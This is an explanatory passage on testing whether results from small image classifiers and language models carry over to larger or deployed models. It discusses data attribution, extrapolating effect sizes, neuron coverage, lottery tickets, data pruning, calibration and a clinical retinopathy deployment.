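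Without such rules, a size series can confuse the effect of size with the effect of bad tuning. If the researcher tunes the learning rate on the smallest network and uses it for every size, the largest network may train badly. Tuning each size separately also solves this, but the extra runs take the most computing power for the largest networks.

The mathematics behind μP gives some reason to expect small networks to be informative. As width grows, a network's outputs approach a limit, and under μP the network still learns useful features in that limit. If the outputs approach a limit both with and without the wrong labels, the difference between them, which is the effect of those labels, also approaches a limit. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite research in which networks of different widths had similar loss curves and similar predictions on individual examples.

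But researchers can't use the theory to work out how wide a network has to be before it is close to the limit, and the effect could shrink or even change sign before it settles. The limit is also specific to one architecture, dataset and length of training, so a CNN's limit provides no information about a transformer's. Larger production models usually differ from small ones in depth and data as well as width.

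### How training data affect small and large networks

Khaddaj and colleagues tested directly whether a change in training data affects small and large networks in the same way. Their main experiment with images was about *data attribution*, which estimates how much each training image contributes to a network's prediction on a test image. The method gives each training image *k* a score s_k(z) for the test image *z*. To predict the network's loss on *z* after training on some subset D of the images, it adds up the scores of the images in D:

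predicted loss(z, D) = Σ s_k(z), for all k in D

Khaddaj and colleagues approximated the scores with TRAK, which is faster than retraining a network on thousands of subsets of the training data. TRAK uses the gradients of a few trained networks (how the output would respond to a small change in each weight). The researchers trained eight networks at each width and averaged the results, because a single network's scores depend partly on its random seed.

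To check the scores, they trained large networks on random subsets D₁, …, D_m and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones:

LDS(z) = Spearman's ρ between the actual and predicted losses over D₁, …, D_m

A perfect method would have a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 1. The researchers computed scores from ResNet-18s of different widths and tested all of these scores against the behaviour of the widest network.

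| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, narrowest network | 241,712 | 44,622 |
| Parameters, widest network | 180.6 million | 714.4 million |
| Ratio | 747 | 16,010 |
| Result | LDS falls from 0.21 to 0.19 at most | LDS drops sharply only for proxies over 1,000 times smaller |

The paper has some inconsistencies. The text says the ImageNet proxies are up to 1,000 times smaller than the largest network, but the appendix gives a ratio of 747. The text also gives the range of ImageNet widths as 10,000 to 1, while the appendix lists only 32 to 1. The caption under the main plots labels them CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the text discusses ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The appendix plots CIFAR-100 separately, so the text is probably right.

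On ImageNet, a network with about 240,000 parameters was nearly as useful for attribution as the 181-million-parameter network. But an LDS of 0.21 is low, so neither network did well. Khaddaj and colleagues blame the low score on the limits of current attribution methods and the randomness of training, and warn that better methods might show a different trade-off between size and quality.

The CIFAR-10 result is less encouraging for the smallest networks. Only the three narrowest ResNets, with about 701,000, 176,000 and 45,000 parameters, are over 1,000 times smaller than the widest. LeNet-5 is about as small as the narrowest. A LeNet-sized proxy may be adequate for a target with a few million parameters, but this experiment is a reason to doubt that for a target with hundreds of millions.

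In another test, the researchers removed different groups of CIFAR-10 training images, such as those most similar to a given test image, and trained eight networks on each reduced dataset. They compared ResNet-18s at a quarter of the normal width with ones at double width, which have 64 times as many parameters. The *margin*, a measure of how strongly a network favours the right answer, rose and fell together in the two sizes, and the relationship was nearly linear. This test is closer to the shirt-label study because it measures the effect of the data directly, but it covers only four test images.

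Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of about 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten collections of text, then measured their losses on six test sets. Six of the collections came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and data-selection methods had picked the text for the other four. On each test set, the collections that gave a small model a low loss generally did the same for the 760-million-parameter model. The smallest models were trained with 1/370 of the computing power, but their losses still correlated highly with the largest model's on four test sets, though less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

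The correlation was also high on HellaSwag and COPA, two multiple-choice tests where the small models did no better than guessing. This is possible because accuracy counts only the top answer, while loss depends on the probability that the model gives the correct one. Suppose two small models both get a four-option question wrong, but one gives the correct option a probability of 20% and the other gives it 24%. Their losses (the negative logarithm of the probability) are 1.61 and 1.43, so the second model's training text was better for this question. A small model's loss can therefore indicate which data would help a stronger model, even on a task the small model cannot do.

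This is good evidence for using weak proxies to compare training datasets, as long as researchers measure loss and not only accuracy. It is much weaker evidence for using them to estimate the size of an effect. Suppose a proxy trained separately on three datasets reaches losses of 4.0, 3.8 and 3.4, and the target reaches 2.50, 2.45 and 2.35. The correlation is perfect, but the gaps between the target's losses are a quarter as large.

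High correlations are also easier to get when the datasets differ greatly, and one of the ten collections consisted of text chosen to make performance worse. The researchers trained only one model of each size on each collection, so two similar datasets might easily swap ranks if the training were repeated. In a separate test, Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to select training text for the 760-million-parameter model. Every proxy's selection beat a random one, but the benefit began to fall once the proxy's computing power was down to about a quarter of the large model's. Selecting individual texts seems to need a closer match between the proxy and the large model than comparing whole collections does.

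The results also don't show that small and large networks make the same mistakes. The losses of the small and large models on individual test items correlated well for most of HellaSwag but less well for SQuAD. A study that repairs or explains particular errors depends on the models agreeing on individual items, so it can't rely on the averages.

These proxies were also weak only because they were small. The researchers trained them properly and on the same kind of data as the large models, so the experiments provide no evidence about networks with induced defects.

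### Extrapolating to a size nobody has trained

The researchers in the shirt-label study have effects of 8, 4 and 2 points, and the website's classifier has 100 million parameters. Let *k* be the number of tenfold increases from 10,000 parameters, so that k = 4 for the website. At least three simple curves describe the results reasonably well:

- Halving: 8 × 0.5^k
- A floor of one point: 1 + 7 × 0.4^k
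- A straight line in the logarithm of size, fitted by least squares: 7.67 − 3k

| Parameters | Measured | Halving | Floor | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| 10⁵ | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 10⁶ | 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10⁷ | | 1.0 | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| 10⁸ | | 0.5 | 1.2 | −4.3 |

The curves are never more than 0.9 points apart at the measured sizes. But at 100 million parameters, one predicts that wrong shirt labels do slight harm, another predicts more than twice as much harm, and another predicts that the wrong labels make the classifier better at recognising coats.

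The noise between seeds determines whether the data can distinguish the curves. Suppose the coat error rate has a standard deviation of 2 points across identically trained networks. With 20 networks in each group, the standard error of each measured effect is 2 × √(2/20) = 0.63 points. If the true relationship is a straight line, the first effect minus twice the second plus the third should be zero. Here it is 8 − 8 + 2 = 2. The standard error of this combination is √6 × 0.63 = 1.55, so 2 is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, and all three curves remain possible.

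Ruling out the straight line at the usual 95% level would require a standard error below about 0.42 points for each effect, which takes about 47 networks in each group. Separating the halving curve from the floor would take nearly 800 networks in each group, because the two differ by at most 0.2 points at the measured sizes. More seeds don't reduce noise from the test set, because all the networks are tested on the same 1,000 coats.

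Training models at a fourth size is usually a better use of computing power than training hundreds more seeds. At 10 million parameters, the straight line is already more than two points below the other curves, and the gap between the halving curve and the floor curve has more than doubled.

Fitting only one curve can give false confidence. With 20 networks in each group, the straight line's 95% interval for the website's classifier runs from about −7.1 to −1.6 points. That range excludes both other curves' predictions, even though the data don't rule those curves out. The interval accounts for variation between seeds but not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

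Other knowledge can sometimes rule out a curve. If the baseline coat error also keeps halving, it will be 1.25% at 100 million parameters. An effect of −4.3 points is then impossible, because it would make the error rate negative. The theory of wide networks also favours curves that flatten out, although it doesn't specify where. The researchers could reasonably report that they expect a small harmful effect, perhaps between half a point and a little over one point, if the trend continues across two more tenfold increases in size. They couldn't promise that the effect is large enough to justify cleaning the labels. Some findings do change in larger networks, as the lottery ticket findings did (see the next section).

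### When more models weaken an accepted measure

Adding architectures and datasets can also undermine a finding that had looked secure. *Neuron coverage*, which DeepXplore introduced in 2017, measures how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a network. A unit counts as covered if at least one image pushes its output above a threshold *t*:

NC(T, t) = number of units whose output exceeds t for some image in T / total number of units

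Coverage testing for neural networks comes from software testing, where programmers try to run every line of code at least once. Researchers built tools that alter images until the images activate units that earlier tests did not. They assumed that tests with higher coverage would expose more faults and that retraining on them would improve the network. Later researchers, including Yan and colleagues, questioned these assumptions, but they too used fairly small models and datasets.

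*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated Yan and colleagues' experiments and extended them to four datasets and nine models. The models ranged from LeNet-1, with 3,246 parameters, to a version of VGG-16 with 33.7 million. The new dataset, EuroSAT, contains satellite images with a higher resolution than the images in the other datasets. The team also added ResNet-56, because coverage is easy to raise in a small network. They call ResNet-56 a larger model, but with 860,000 parameters it is larger only in depth.

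Researchers used a tool called DeepHunter to alter training images, for example by rotating or blurring them, and retrained networks on the altered images that the networks misclassified. None of the measures of network quality rose steadily as coverage increased. By itself, this is weak evidence that coverage doesn't help, because variation between random seeds would probably interrupt the rise even if coverage improved quality on average.

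In a second, more informative comparison, the team retrained some networks on misclassified images that increased coverage and others on misclassified images that didn't. If coverage matters, the first group should have been more robust. None of the eleven measures showed a significant difference, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but there was no sign of the large benefit that would justify building tools around coverage.

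Yang and colleagues also compared DeepHunter with two methods that use a network's gradients to find small image changes that fool it. The gradient-based methods caused significantly more misclassifications (p < 0.001). Unlike them, DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, so the team tested whether this explained the difference. A version of DeepHunter limited to simple pixel changes did about as well as one limited to rotation, blurring and similar changes (p = 0.45). But the gradient-based methods can't replace DeepHunter, because retraining on their images did not repair the failures DeepHunter found and lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024).

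The team repeated the experiment across many models, but pooled them in its statistical tests and did not estimate whether coverage becomes more or less useful as networks grow. Still, it found no support across a wide range of networks for an assumption that had seemed natural by analogy with ordinary software.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 studies published up to April 2025 and found no consensus on how to evaluate coverage measures. LeNet was still the most common type of model, appearing in 50 of the studies, ahead of VGG in 44 and ResNet in 41. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (January 2026) critically re-examined a newer measure, which considers whole layers and the distribution of their outputs.

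Other researchers have moved on to much larger models. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) compares how much computation existing measures need before choosing which ones to test. It leaves out one measure, originally tested on fully connected networks, whose computation grows with the square of the number of units. With 1,000 times as many units, that measure would need a million times the computation. A method can therefore be impractical on larger models because it needs too much computation, even if it would still work.

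### Measuring whether a study would repeat

Once researchers have results from several datasets or architectures, they need to know how much those results depend on the particular ones they chose. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, propose a way to measure this. They imagine repeating the whole study twice, each time with *n* newly chosen conditions, such as datasets. External validity is then the probability that the two sets of results are similar:

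E_n(P, ε) = Pr(MMD(X, X′) ≤ ε)

Here P is the distribution of possible results, X and X′ are the results of the two imagined studies, and ε is the largest acceptable difference. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between two sets of results using a *kernel*, a function that scores how alike two individual results are. The researcher chooses a kernel to match the question. One kernel compares the position of a single method in the ranking, another compares which methods rank highest, and a third compares the whole ranking.

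Suppose researchers test two repair methods, A and B, on small networks trained on ten image datasets, and record only which method wins on each. The kernel is 1 if two datasets have the same winner and 0 otherwise, so the distance between two such studies is √2 times the difference in A's share of wins. Under the strict tolerance that Matteucci and Neumann use in several of their examples, the shares may differ by at most about 0.22. If A wins on 70% of all the datasets the researchers might have chosen, two studies of ten datasets each will agree this closely about 78% of the time. Reaching 95% takes roughly 33 datasets per study.

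Researchers don't know the true share in advance, but they can use a pilot study to estimate how many datasets they need. Matteucci and Neumann prove that the distance between repeated studies shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of datasets. They tested the procedure on existing results for 32 ways of converting categories into numbers, adding ten datasets at a time. After 20 datasets, the procedure estimated that 13 were enough for 95% validity, and stopped. When calculated from all 40 datasets, the validity with 13 was 97.5%.

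Researchers could use this measure to compare methods on small image classifiers, though Matteucci and Neumann's examples are about other kinds of model. The researchers would average over the seeds, choose datasets at random from a defined pool, and calculate the measure separately for each network size. The value can be high even when neither method reliably wins. For example, if methods A and B each win on half of the datasets, two large studies will have closely matching results, with neither method better.

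The measure can't solve the extrapolation problem in the shirt-label study. Matteucci and Neumann's estimates apply to the pool of conditions that a study samples from, and they extend further only if that pool represents the cases of interest. If researchers chose network sizes at random between 10,000 and a million parameters, a high value would show only that another study within that range would get similar results. The website's classifier has 100 million parameters, which is outside that range.

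## Repeating the result on a large or deployed model

The most direct way to find out whether a result carries over is to repeat the experiment on the target model. Researchers usually can't do this in full, with dozens of training runs per condition, but the check can be much smaller than the original study. The small networks have already given them a definite prediction to test, and a few runs are often enough to show that a prediction is badly wrong.

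### Designing the check

In the invented shirt-label study, the size series led the researchers to expect that wrong labels add between half a point and a little over one point to the website's error rate on coats. If the company had its staff correct the labels on all its shirts, the engineers could train the 100-million-parameter classifier on the corrected labels and compare it with the production model, which was trained on the sellers' labels. This check would take one extra training run and would use the sellers' real mistakes instead of random ones.

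Suppose the coat error rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across identical training runs at this size, and the test set is large enough to add little noise. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of √2 × 0.2 = 0.28 points. The engineers would almost certainly detect an effect of 1.2 points, which is over four standard errors, but they could easily miss an effect of 0.5 points, which is only 1.8. With four runs on each set of labels, the standard error falls to 0.14 points, and even the smaller effect would be clear. One pair of runs can't show how much the error rate varies between seeds, so the engineers would have to estimate that from earlier retrainings of the same model.

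The production model may also be an atypical run. If the engineers had trained five versions and deployed the one with the fewest coat errors, it would be about 0.23 points better than average by luck alone. Comparing it with a single new run would hide almost half of a 0.5-point improvement due to the corrected labels.

With so few runs, researchers should test the prediction under the conditions where it is most likely to fail, which usually means the target's normal training recipe. Copying the proxy's low learning rate or short training into a large network makes the check easier to pass and less informative. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that the finding holds in the target, and they choose a check that it would pass 90% of the time if it holds and 40% of the time if it doesn't. A pass raises their confidence to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20) = 69%. If a false finding would pass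 only 10% of the time, a pass would raise their confidence to 90%.

The researchers should write down their prediction before the run, including the measure, the expected range, and the result that would count as a failure. Here they might write that coat errors should be 0.5 to 1.2 points higher with the sellers' labels, that a negative difference counts against the finding, and that a difference from zero to 0.5 calls for three more pairs of runs. Without a written prediction, they could decide afterwards that they had expected a tiny effect all along.

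### Lottery tickets

The lottery ticket hypothesis has one of the best-documented histories of a small-network finding that ran into trouble at larger scale. Engineers could already remove most of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, which they call *pruning*. But if they started training with so few weights, the network usually did worse. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could have reached the same accuracy by itself. They called this subnetwork a *winning ticket*, because its random starting weights happened to be good ones. They looked for it as follows:

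1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values, then repeat from step 2.

After 15 rounds, about 3.5% of the weights remain (0.8¹⁵ = 0.035). As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the same surviving connections but gave them new random weights. If the control does just as well, the original starting weights gave no advantage.

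The first network in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" was an MLP with 266,000 weights, trained on MNIST. (Papers on lottery tickets call it LeNet, but it is not the convolutional LeNet-5.) With 21% of its weights left, the ticket reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. It stayed at least as accurate as the full network until only 3.6% of the weights were left, while the control began to lose accuracy at 21%. The results were even stronger for three small CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, where tickets were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks.

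In the same paper, the method already failed to find winning tickets in two deeper CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 at the usual learning rate of 0.1, and the control did equally well. It worked better at 0.01, but the full networks were less accurate at that rate. *Warmup*, which gradually raises the learning rate at the start of training, partly solved the problem. Frankle and Carbin listed this sensitivity to the learning rate as a limitation, and said they had not tried ImageNet because the method needs 15 or more training runs in a row.

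*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) then tested the claim on larger networks. The table gives test accuracy with the surviving weights reset to their original values.

| Network and dataset | Training recipe | Full network | Ticket | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | standard | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | standard | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
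| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | low learning rate | 88.8% | 89.0% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | warmup | 89.7% | 89.6% | 85.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | standard | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | low learning rate | 91.7% | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | warmup | 93.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | standard | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | standard | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% |

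The learning rate seems to matter more here than the number of parameters, so the table doesn't show that lottery tickets exist only in small networks. The method fails on ResNet-20 with the standard recipe, although ResNet-20 has 274,000 parameters, almost the same as the MLP. It succeeds on VGG-16, which has 14.7 million parameters, if the recipe includes warmup. A researcher could therefore have discovered the problem with little compute by training a small ResNet with the standard recipe.

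On ImageNet, the team saved computing power by removing all the unwanted weights in a single step instead of over many rounds. Frankle and Carbin had found that single-step pruning gives worse tickets on MNIST, so the ImageNet failures alone could have been caused by this shortcut. But ResNet-20 and VGG-16 also failed with the full, multi-round procedure, which makes that explanation less likely.

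Frankle and colleagues also looked for the reason. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, but showed them the examples in different random orders. They then mixed the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions:

W = (1 − α)W₁ + αW₂

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the error of the mixture never rises more than two points above the average error of the two networks, the outcome of training is *stable*. At the extreme levels of pruning in the table, tickets matched the full network only when they were stable. The MLP was stable from the start, but most of the other networks became stable only after some training.

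The researchers therefore *rewound* the surviving weights to their values from shortly after training began, instead of resetting them to their original values. Tickets in ResNet-20 became stable after 500 steps, or 0.8% of training, and those in ResNet-50 after five of its 90 epochs. They also began to match the full networks' accuracy at about the same points.

Rewinding kept the method useful but weakened the original claim, which was about networks at initialization, before any training. Part of that claim's appeal was the prospect of training a small network from the start. A rewound ticket depends on some training of the full network, and researchers still have to train that network to the end to find out which weights to keep. Frankle and colleagues therefore began calling these subnetworks "matching" subnetworks instead of winning tickets.

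Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021) argued in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* that even some of the successes on small networks came from comparing tickets with badly trained full networks, which are easier to match. With a learning rate of 0.005 and about 78 epochs, the original ResNet-20 experiment gave accuracies of 88.0% for the full network, 87.1% for the ticket and 80.3% for the control. When they trained for 160 epochs, the figures were 89.6%, 87.4% and 82.9%, so the gap between the full network and the ticket grew from 0.9 to 2.2 points. With a larger learning rate, the full network exceeded 92%.

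They proposed a stricter definition with pass marks. On CIFAR-10, a ticket had to come within half a point of the best-trained full network and beat the control by more than half a point. On ImageNet, it could be up to 1.5 points behind. No ticket in their experiments clearly passed. Many passed on CIFAR if they only had to match a full network trained at the same learning rate, but none did on ImageNet or on a smaller version of it. The pass marks are somewhat arbitrary, and the original ResNet-20 experiment, with its deficit of 0.9 points, would have failed even before the longer training. Still, agreeing on pass marks in advance would have prevented some of the later arguments about whether tickets existed.

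Recent research mostly accepts the limited version. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters*, a 2025 paper on adapting trained networks, and *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) both report that the early evidence came from small networks or from resetting to initialization, and that rewinding extends it to larger ones. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked why a ticket's pattern of connections helps so little in a network with different starting weights. Two networks can learn the same features but store them in different units, so the team reordered the pattern to match the new network's units. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the weights removed, this raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.4%, compared with 91.2% for the ticket with its own early weights. The method worked better in wider networks, so size doesn't always weaken a finding.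 It also helped on ImageNet, but a significant gap remained.

In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) found that much of the missing information is in the signs of the weights (whether each is positive or negative). They used a pruning method that reaches 74.7% accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 that keeps a tenth of its weights. Training the same connections from new random weights gave 70.6%, while keeping the learned signs but randomizing the sizes of the weights gave 74.9%. About half of the signs changed during training, mostly in the first ten epochs, so the starting weights contained almost no information about the final signs. This could explain why rewinding to an early epoch works where resetting to the start doesn't, although the pruning method differs from the one in the original experiments. The researchers could only partly make up for the missing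 signs without first training a full network, and they regard closing the rest of the gap as an open problem.

Some researchers now doubt that the lottery ticket method's repeated rounds of training are necessary. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) describes a method that removes weights gradually during one training run and reports better accuracy than the repeated procedure. If this result holds generally, the lottery ticket method will matter more for studying how networks learn than for making them smaller.

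### Choosing which training images to keep

Data pruning removes images from the training set instead of weights from the network. Researchers give each image a score for how much it contributes to learning, then discard the images with the worst scores. One such score, EL2N, comes from *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), by Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite. It measures how wrong a partly trained network is about an image:

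EL2N = √Σ (p_c − y_c)²

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class *c*, y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and the sum covers all classes. The score is then averaged over several networks. If there are three classes and the network gives a shirt probabilities of 0.7 for "shirt", 0.2 for "coat" and 0.1 for "bag", its score is √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.37. If the network gives 0.2 for "shirt" and 0.7 for "coat", the score is 1.07. Paul and colleagues could discard about half of CIFAR-10, keeping the images with high scores, without losing accuracy.

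Successes like this raised hopes of saving much more computing power. A network's error usually falls as a power of the number of training images, so each further improvement takes more images than the last. If error is proportional to N^(−0.25), where N is the number of images, halving it takes 16 times as many. Sorscher and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, showed in theory that removing images according to a good enough score could make error fall faster than a power law, because the network would learn more from each image that remained. They confirmed the faster fall in experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of house numbers.

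They then compared ten scores on ImageNet. Most of the scores that had performed well before did poorly at this scale. The best ones still worked but needed a lot of computation and a label for every image, which makes them less attractive for the huge datasets where pruning would save the most. The general claim that choosing images well can beat a power law therefore held up much better on ImageNet than the ranking of the methods did. This fits Grosse's argument that claims about which algorithm is better are especially hard to carry over.

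Part of the reason may be the number of images per class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class and ImageNet about 1,280. In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, a researcher with plenty of data should keep the hard images, but one with little data should keep the easy ones. Keeping the images scored as hardest could therefore be right for one dataset and wrong for another, even if the score measures difficulty accurately in both. ImageNet also differs from CIFAR-10 in image size, number of classes and label quality, so this explanation needs a separate test, such as shrinking CIFAR-10 to 1,280 images per class and checking whether the scores get worse.

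*DeepCore* (2022), a software library that implements many data-selection methods, compared them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Various methods did best under particular conditions, but random selection remained a strong competitor. Attempts to repeat a data-pruning result on the target model should therefore include random selection, which requires no computation to score the images and may work as well.

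### Calibration

With calibration, the large model's behaviour has changed over time. A classifier's *confidence* is the probability it gives to its chosen label, and the classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the test images into groups by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

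where n_g is the number of images in group *g* and N is the total. If a network has 90% confidence in each of 1,000 images and gets 800 right, its ECE is 10%.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo and colleagues compared a small LeNet with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The LeNet classified about 55% of the images correctly, and its confidence was close to its accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 5%. The ResNet classified about 69% correctly but was badly overconfident, with an ECE of about 16.5%. A researcher using the LeNet as a proxy could have predicted from experience with other networks that the ResNet would be more accurate, but would have had no warning that it would be overconfident.

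Guo and colleagues also found that making networks deeper or wider tended to worsen calibration. Many people concluded that larger and more modern networks are overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer and colleagues tested newer image classifiers, including transformers, and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated. The newest designs, particularly those without convolutions, were well calibrated. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the differences in calibration, so Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was a major factor.

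The result changed again with vision foundation models, which are general-purpose networks pretrained on very large image collections. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that these models tend to be *under*confident on images like those in their training data. The models' calibration held up better than that of older networks on images that differed from the training data.

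So a LeNet would have been a misleading proxy for a large ResNet in 2017, though the same LeNet might have been a better proxy for some 2021 classifiers. By 2025, the target models could err in the opposite direction. Repeating a result on a large model gives evidence about that generation of models, so researchers should repeat the check when the target's architecture or training method changes.

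The standard correction applies to newer models better than the original description of the problem does. Guo and colleagues divided a network's raw output scores by a single number, the temperature, which they chose using held-out images. This reduced the ResNet's ECE to about 1% without changing any of its predicted labels. The same adjustment can make an underconfident model more confident. Hekler and colleagues found that such corrections work well for foundation models on familiar kinds of image, but less reliably on images that differ a lot from the training data.

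As with calibration and lottery tickets, some defences against adversarial images (pictures with small changes designed to fool a network) looked good on MNIST but did not hold up on natural images.

### Classifiers in use

A result can hold for a large network on a test set and still fail once that network is part of a working system. One reason is that other parts of the system use more than the predicted label. Many companies accept a classifier's answer automatically if its confidence is above a threshold and send the other images to a person. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, examined what would happen if engineers replaced the full network in such a system with a lottery ticket of similar accuracy. Kim set the threshold so that the full network would send about 10% of images to review, then kept the same threshold for the lottery ticket.

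A ResNet-18 with 80% of its weights removed was almost as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the original (94.4% versus 94.5%), but the decision to accept or review changed for 8.5% of the images. If both networks send 10% of images to review, about 4.25% must move in each direction. The replacement would then accept about 42 of every 100 images that the original sent to a person. On ten easy ImageNet classes, a ticket from a more modern network was slightly *more* accurate than the original and still changed 9.7% of the decisions.

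Kim proves that even two networks that give the same label to every image can disagree on any share of these decisions. An image with 82% confidence in one network and 78% in the other gets the same label from both, but only one of them accepts it if the threshold is 80%. For small changes in confidence, the share of decisions that change is roughly

share changed ≈ (density of images near the threshold) × (average size of the change there)

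If 2% of the images fall in each 0.01 interval of confidence near the threshold, an average change of 0.04 in confidence alters about 8% of the decisions.

Retraining may cause much of this disagreement whether or not anyone removes weights, so these figures don't show that sparse networks are unusually disruptive. In the same experiment, choosing connections at random within each layer changed 8.6% of the decisions, and Kim warns against attributing the disagreement to sparsity alone. The ticket was also only 0.06 points more accurate than a control with new random weights, so it would not have met Ma and colleagues' standard for a winning ticket. The review system was a simulation on public datasets. The experiment still gives a good reason to check a production model's decisions at its actual threshold, as well as its accuracy.

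In *How May Deep Learning Testing Inform Model Generalizability?*, Giordano, Pontillo and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how a Fashion-MNIST classifier would do outside the laboratory. Their CNN was 92% to 93% accurate in eight training set-ups. When they cut the test images vertically down the middle, so that part of each garment was missing, accuracy fell to between 25% and 32%. Fewer than a tenth of the network's "trousers" and "dress" labels were correct, but for sandals, sneakers and bags the figure stayed above 70%, perhaps because half of a shoe or bag is still easy to recognise.

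Giordano and colleagues call their study preliminary, but their conclusion that existing models would not work properly on imperfect images goes further than their evidence supports. They tested one kind of damage on one small network, which had never seen cropped images in training, and they did not measure how often real photographs look like that. Their result shows that a high score on neat pictures does not guarantee a good score on cropped ones. The factory inspection systems that Abbassi and colleagues studied are better evidence about deployment, because their images came from actual production lines.

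Even tests on real images don't reveal every problem. In 2018 and 2019, Google introduced a system in Thai clinics to check photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In earlier tests, it had correctly identified more than 90% of people with the disease and more than 90% of those without it. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed the system in use at 11 clinics and interviewed the nurses who operated it.

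The system rejected 21% of about 1,800 images because their quality was too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room nurses could darken properly, and the nurses had little time to retake pictures. Slow internet connections delayed the results, and one clinic's connection failed for two hours during a screening session. When the system rejected an image or found signs of disease, the patient was supposed to see a specialist. This could mean a long journey and a day off work, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study.

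These problems came from rooms, internet connections, workloads and travel, so an experiment with a network of any size would not have revealed them. The classifier itself seems to have done well. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later tested the system on more than 7,600 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, where it detected about 91% of cases of sight-threatening disease and correctly cleared about 95% of people without it. But if the system grades only 79% of images, and disease is equally common among the rejected ones, it will detect only about 72% of all cases (0.79 × 0.91). Detecting the others depends on whether patients travel to a specialist.

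Researchers can prepare for some of this by watching the clinic or factory before they design the experiment. In the Thai case, a visit would have shown that dark photographs were common, and the researchers could then have studied the effect of poor lighting on a small network. But they would still have had to go to the clinics to learn how nurses respond to a rejected image.

### Interpreting one success or failure

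A successful repetition supports the finding for the target model under the conditions tested. If the result also falls within a range that the researchers predicted from models of several sizes, it supports the trend, and they can be more confident about sizes in between. A repetition provides little evidence about a different architecture or defect. For example, finding lottery tickets in ResNet-50 would not have shown whether they exist in transformers, so researchers had to look for them there separately.

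A failure to repeat the result may be weak evidence against it, especially if it comes from one pair of runs. The check on the website's classifier had a standard error of 0.28 points, so a true effect of half a point would fail to reach statistical significance more than half the time. The researchers should first make sure that the check could have detected the effect and that the treatment worked as intended, for instance that the corrected labels were in the training data. If the result still clearly differs from the prediction, the original finding either was false from the start or is true only under certain conditions.

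To tell these apart, researchers should go back to the small network and repeat the original experiment with new seeds and, ideally, newly written code. Kirsch did this in 2023 for the data-pruning paper by Paul and colleagues. The EL2N result held up. The paper had also reported success with GraNd, a score based on a network's gradients, when it was calculated before any training. Kirsch found that this version of GraNd did no better than random selection on CIFAR-10, where it was supposed to work. The software from the time of the original experiments had a bug in the code that reloads saved networks, which may have produced the original result. When a finding fails in its original setting, researchers don't need to ask how far it extends.

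Other groups could, however, reproduce the early lottery ticket results. Even Ma and colleagues, who were among the critics, found a clear advantage over the control when they used a low learning rate. The finding held for those networks trained with that recipe, but it was a mistake to expect it to hold for all networks and recipes.

If the original result does repeat, researchers can change the proxy into the target one step at a time, starting with the differences that are easiest to test. They might move to the standard learning rate, then a deeper network, then a larger dataset, and note where the effect disappears. The lottery ticket effect disappeared at the standard learning rate, in a network with fewer than 300,000 parameters. An effect may also disappear only when two differences change together, in which case researchers will need to test combinations.

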